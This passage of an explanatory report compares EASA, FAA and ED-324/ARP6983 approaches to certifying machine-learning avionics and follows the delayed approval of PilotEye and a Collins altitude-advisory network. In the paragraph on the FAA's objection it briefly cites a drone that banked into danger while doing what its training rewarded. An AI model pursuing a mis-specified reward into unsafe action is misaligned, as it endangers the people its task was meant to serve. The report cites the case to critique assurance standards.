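| Confidence | How good the calculated output is, statistically | At least 95% confidence that an output is within 500 feet of the best altitude |
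| Sensitivity | Change in output when an input changes slightly | At most 100 feet for a 1% change in weight |
| Data completeness | Coverage of the valid inputs | Data for every combination of weight and temperature bands |

All of these requirements except the one on data concern the product. They resemble the measurable tests that Wassyng, Maibaum and Lawford wanted for software, but they don't specify the numbers an applicant should meet.

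The two authorities are supposed to converge on ED-324/ARP6983, which a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE has been preparing since 2019. Members first voted on it in an SAE ballot in April 2025 and made about 1,800 comments. The committee then missed its publication target of June 2026. In October 2026 EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the document as a draft, due on 31 December, and an analysis of reinforcement learning was to follow in June 2027.

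The FAA objects that the draft puts too much emphasis on development processes and too little on evaluating the finished system. The committee's descriptions give this objection some support. *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval* (Kaakai, Dmitriev and colleagues, 2022) presents a development lifecycle as the core of the future standard, and the title in EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) begins with "Process Standard". But SAE International and EUROCAE describe the approach as performance-based, on the grounds that safety in machine learning amounts to performance at set thresholds. That claim goes too far, because the drone that banked left into danger was doing exactly what its training rewarded.

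| | EASA guidance | FAA roadmap and issue papers | ED-324/ARP6983 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Common objectives, becoming rules | Agreements for individual projects | Common objectives in an industry standard |
| Levels at first | No A or B | Starting with functions such as level D advice | C and D |
| Product evidence | Performance on independent data, limits on generalisation, robustness | The six characteristics, shown on the deployed system | Performance and error thresholds, checks that the installed model matches the trained one |
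| Process evidence | Data management, records of training, version control | Existing processes, descriptions of the data and training | A full lifecycle for data, design, training and verification |

EASA's central idea, learning assurance, extends development assurance to the learning process. But its definition also requires the result to perform as specified and to cope with new and disturbed inputs, which a record of activities cannot show. EASA and the committee are again building a process standard, though one with more measurement of the product than DO-178C has. The FAA asks for product evidence more directly than either of them, but has put fewer commitments in writing.

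### Whether anyone has certified a learned function

The leading candidate for certification has been PilotEye, a camera system that uses Daedalean's neural network to warn pilots of aircraft, birds and other hazards. The avionics maker Avidyne applied to the FAA in December 2021, with EASA reviewing the system at the same time. The companies sought approval at level C, with the network's weights fixed.

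The expected approval date kept slipping. Aviation Week's Warwick, in *Machine Learning Advances Toward Certification For Cockpit Use*, reported that Daedalean anticipated approval by early 2025. By June 2025, the forecast in AIN's *Situational Intelligence Certifiable AI Empowering Pilots* (2025) had moved to the end of that year. According to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, EASA's AI programme manager later said that an AI traffic-detection system might be certified early in 2026.

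In October 2025 AOPA reported that no authority had yet certified a safety-critical AI system for civil aviation. PilotEye had passed two of its four audits, and the third was due to begin that summer. In conventional software projects, the first two audits examine plans and development work, and the third examines verification. If the authorities followed the same pattern for PilotEye, they had accepted much of the process evidence before judging most of the evidence about what the network does.

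The drone maker Destinus completed its $225 million purchase of Daedalean in January 2026. Neither the companies nor the authorities appear to have announced an approval since then. In July 2026 Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* still described certification for safety-critical roles as a challenge ahead. Dubois's *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* reported that a learned system for warning of runway overruns might come before traffic detection, but that system doesn't seem to have been approved either. As of early December 2026, there is no public evidence that an aviation authority has certified a learned function at level C or above.

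The clearest precedent is at level D. Collins Aerospace built a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, who can ignore it. The company described the network, its operating domain, its training data and its training process to the FAA, and supplied test results showing that the network met its requirements. The FAA then approved an issue paper setting out how this evidence could satisfy the rules for several types of equipment. The FAA didn't relax the assurance requirements just because the network was one component of a larger program.

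Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, conclude from this that applicants can certify machine learning under existing processes. However, they report an agreed means of compliance, which is a step short of a certified product. The function was also favourable for testing, because the network replaces a slower conventional algorithm that engineers can run to get the right answer for as many test cases as they like. Developers of a traffic-detection system have no such algorithm. They must find or stage real encounters, or simulate them and justify relying on the simulator.
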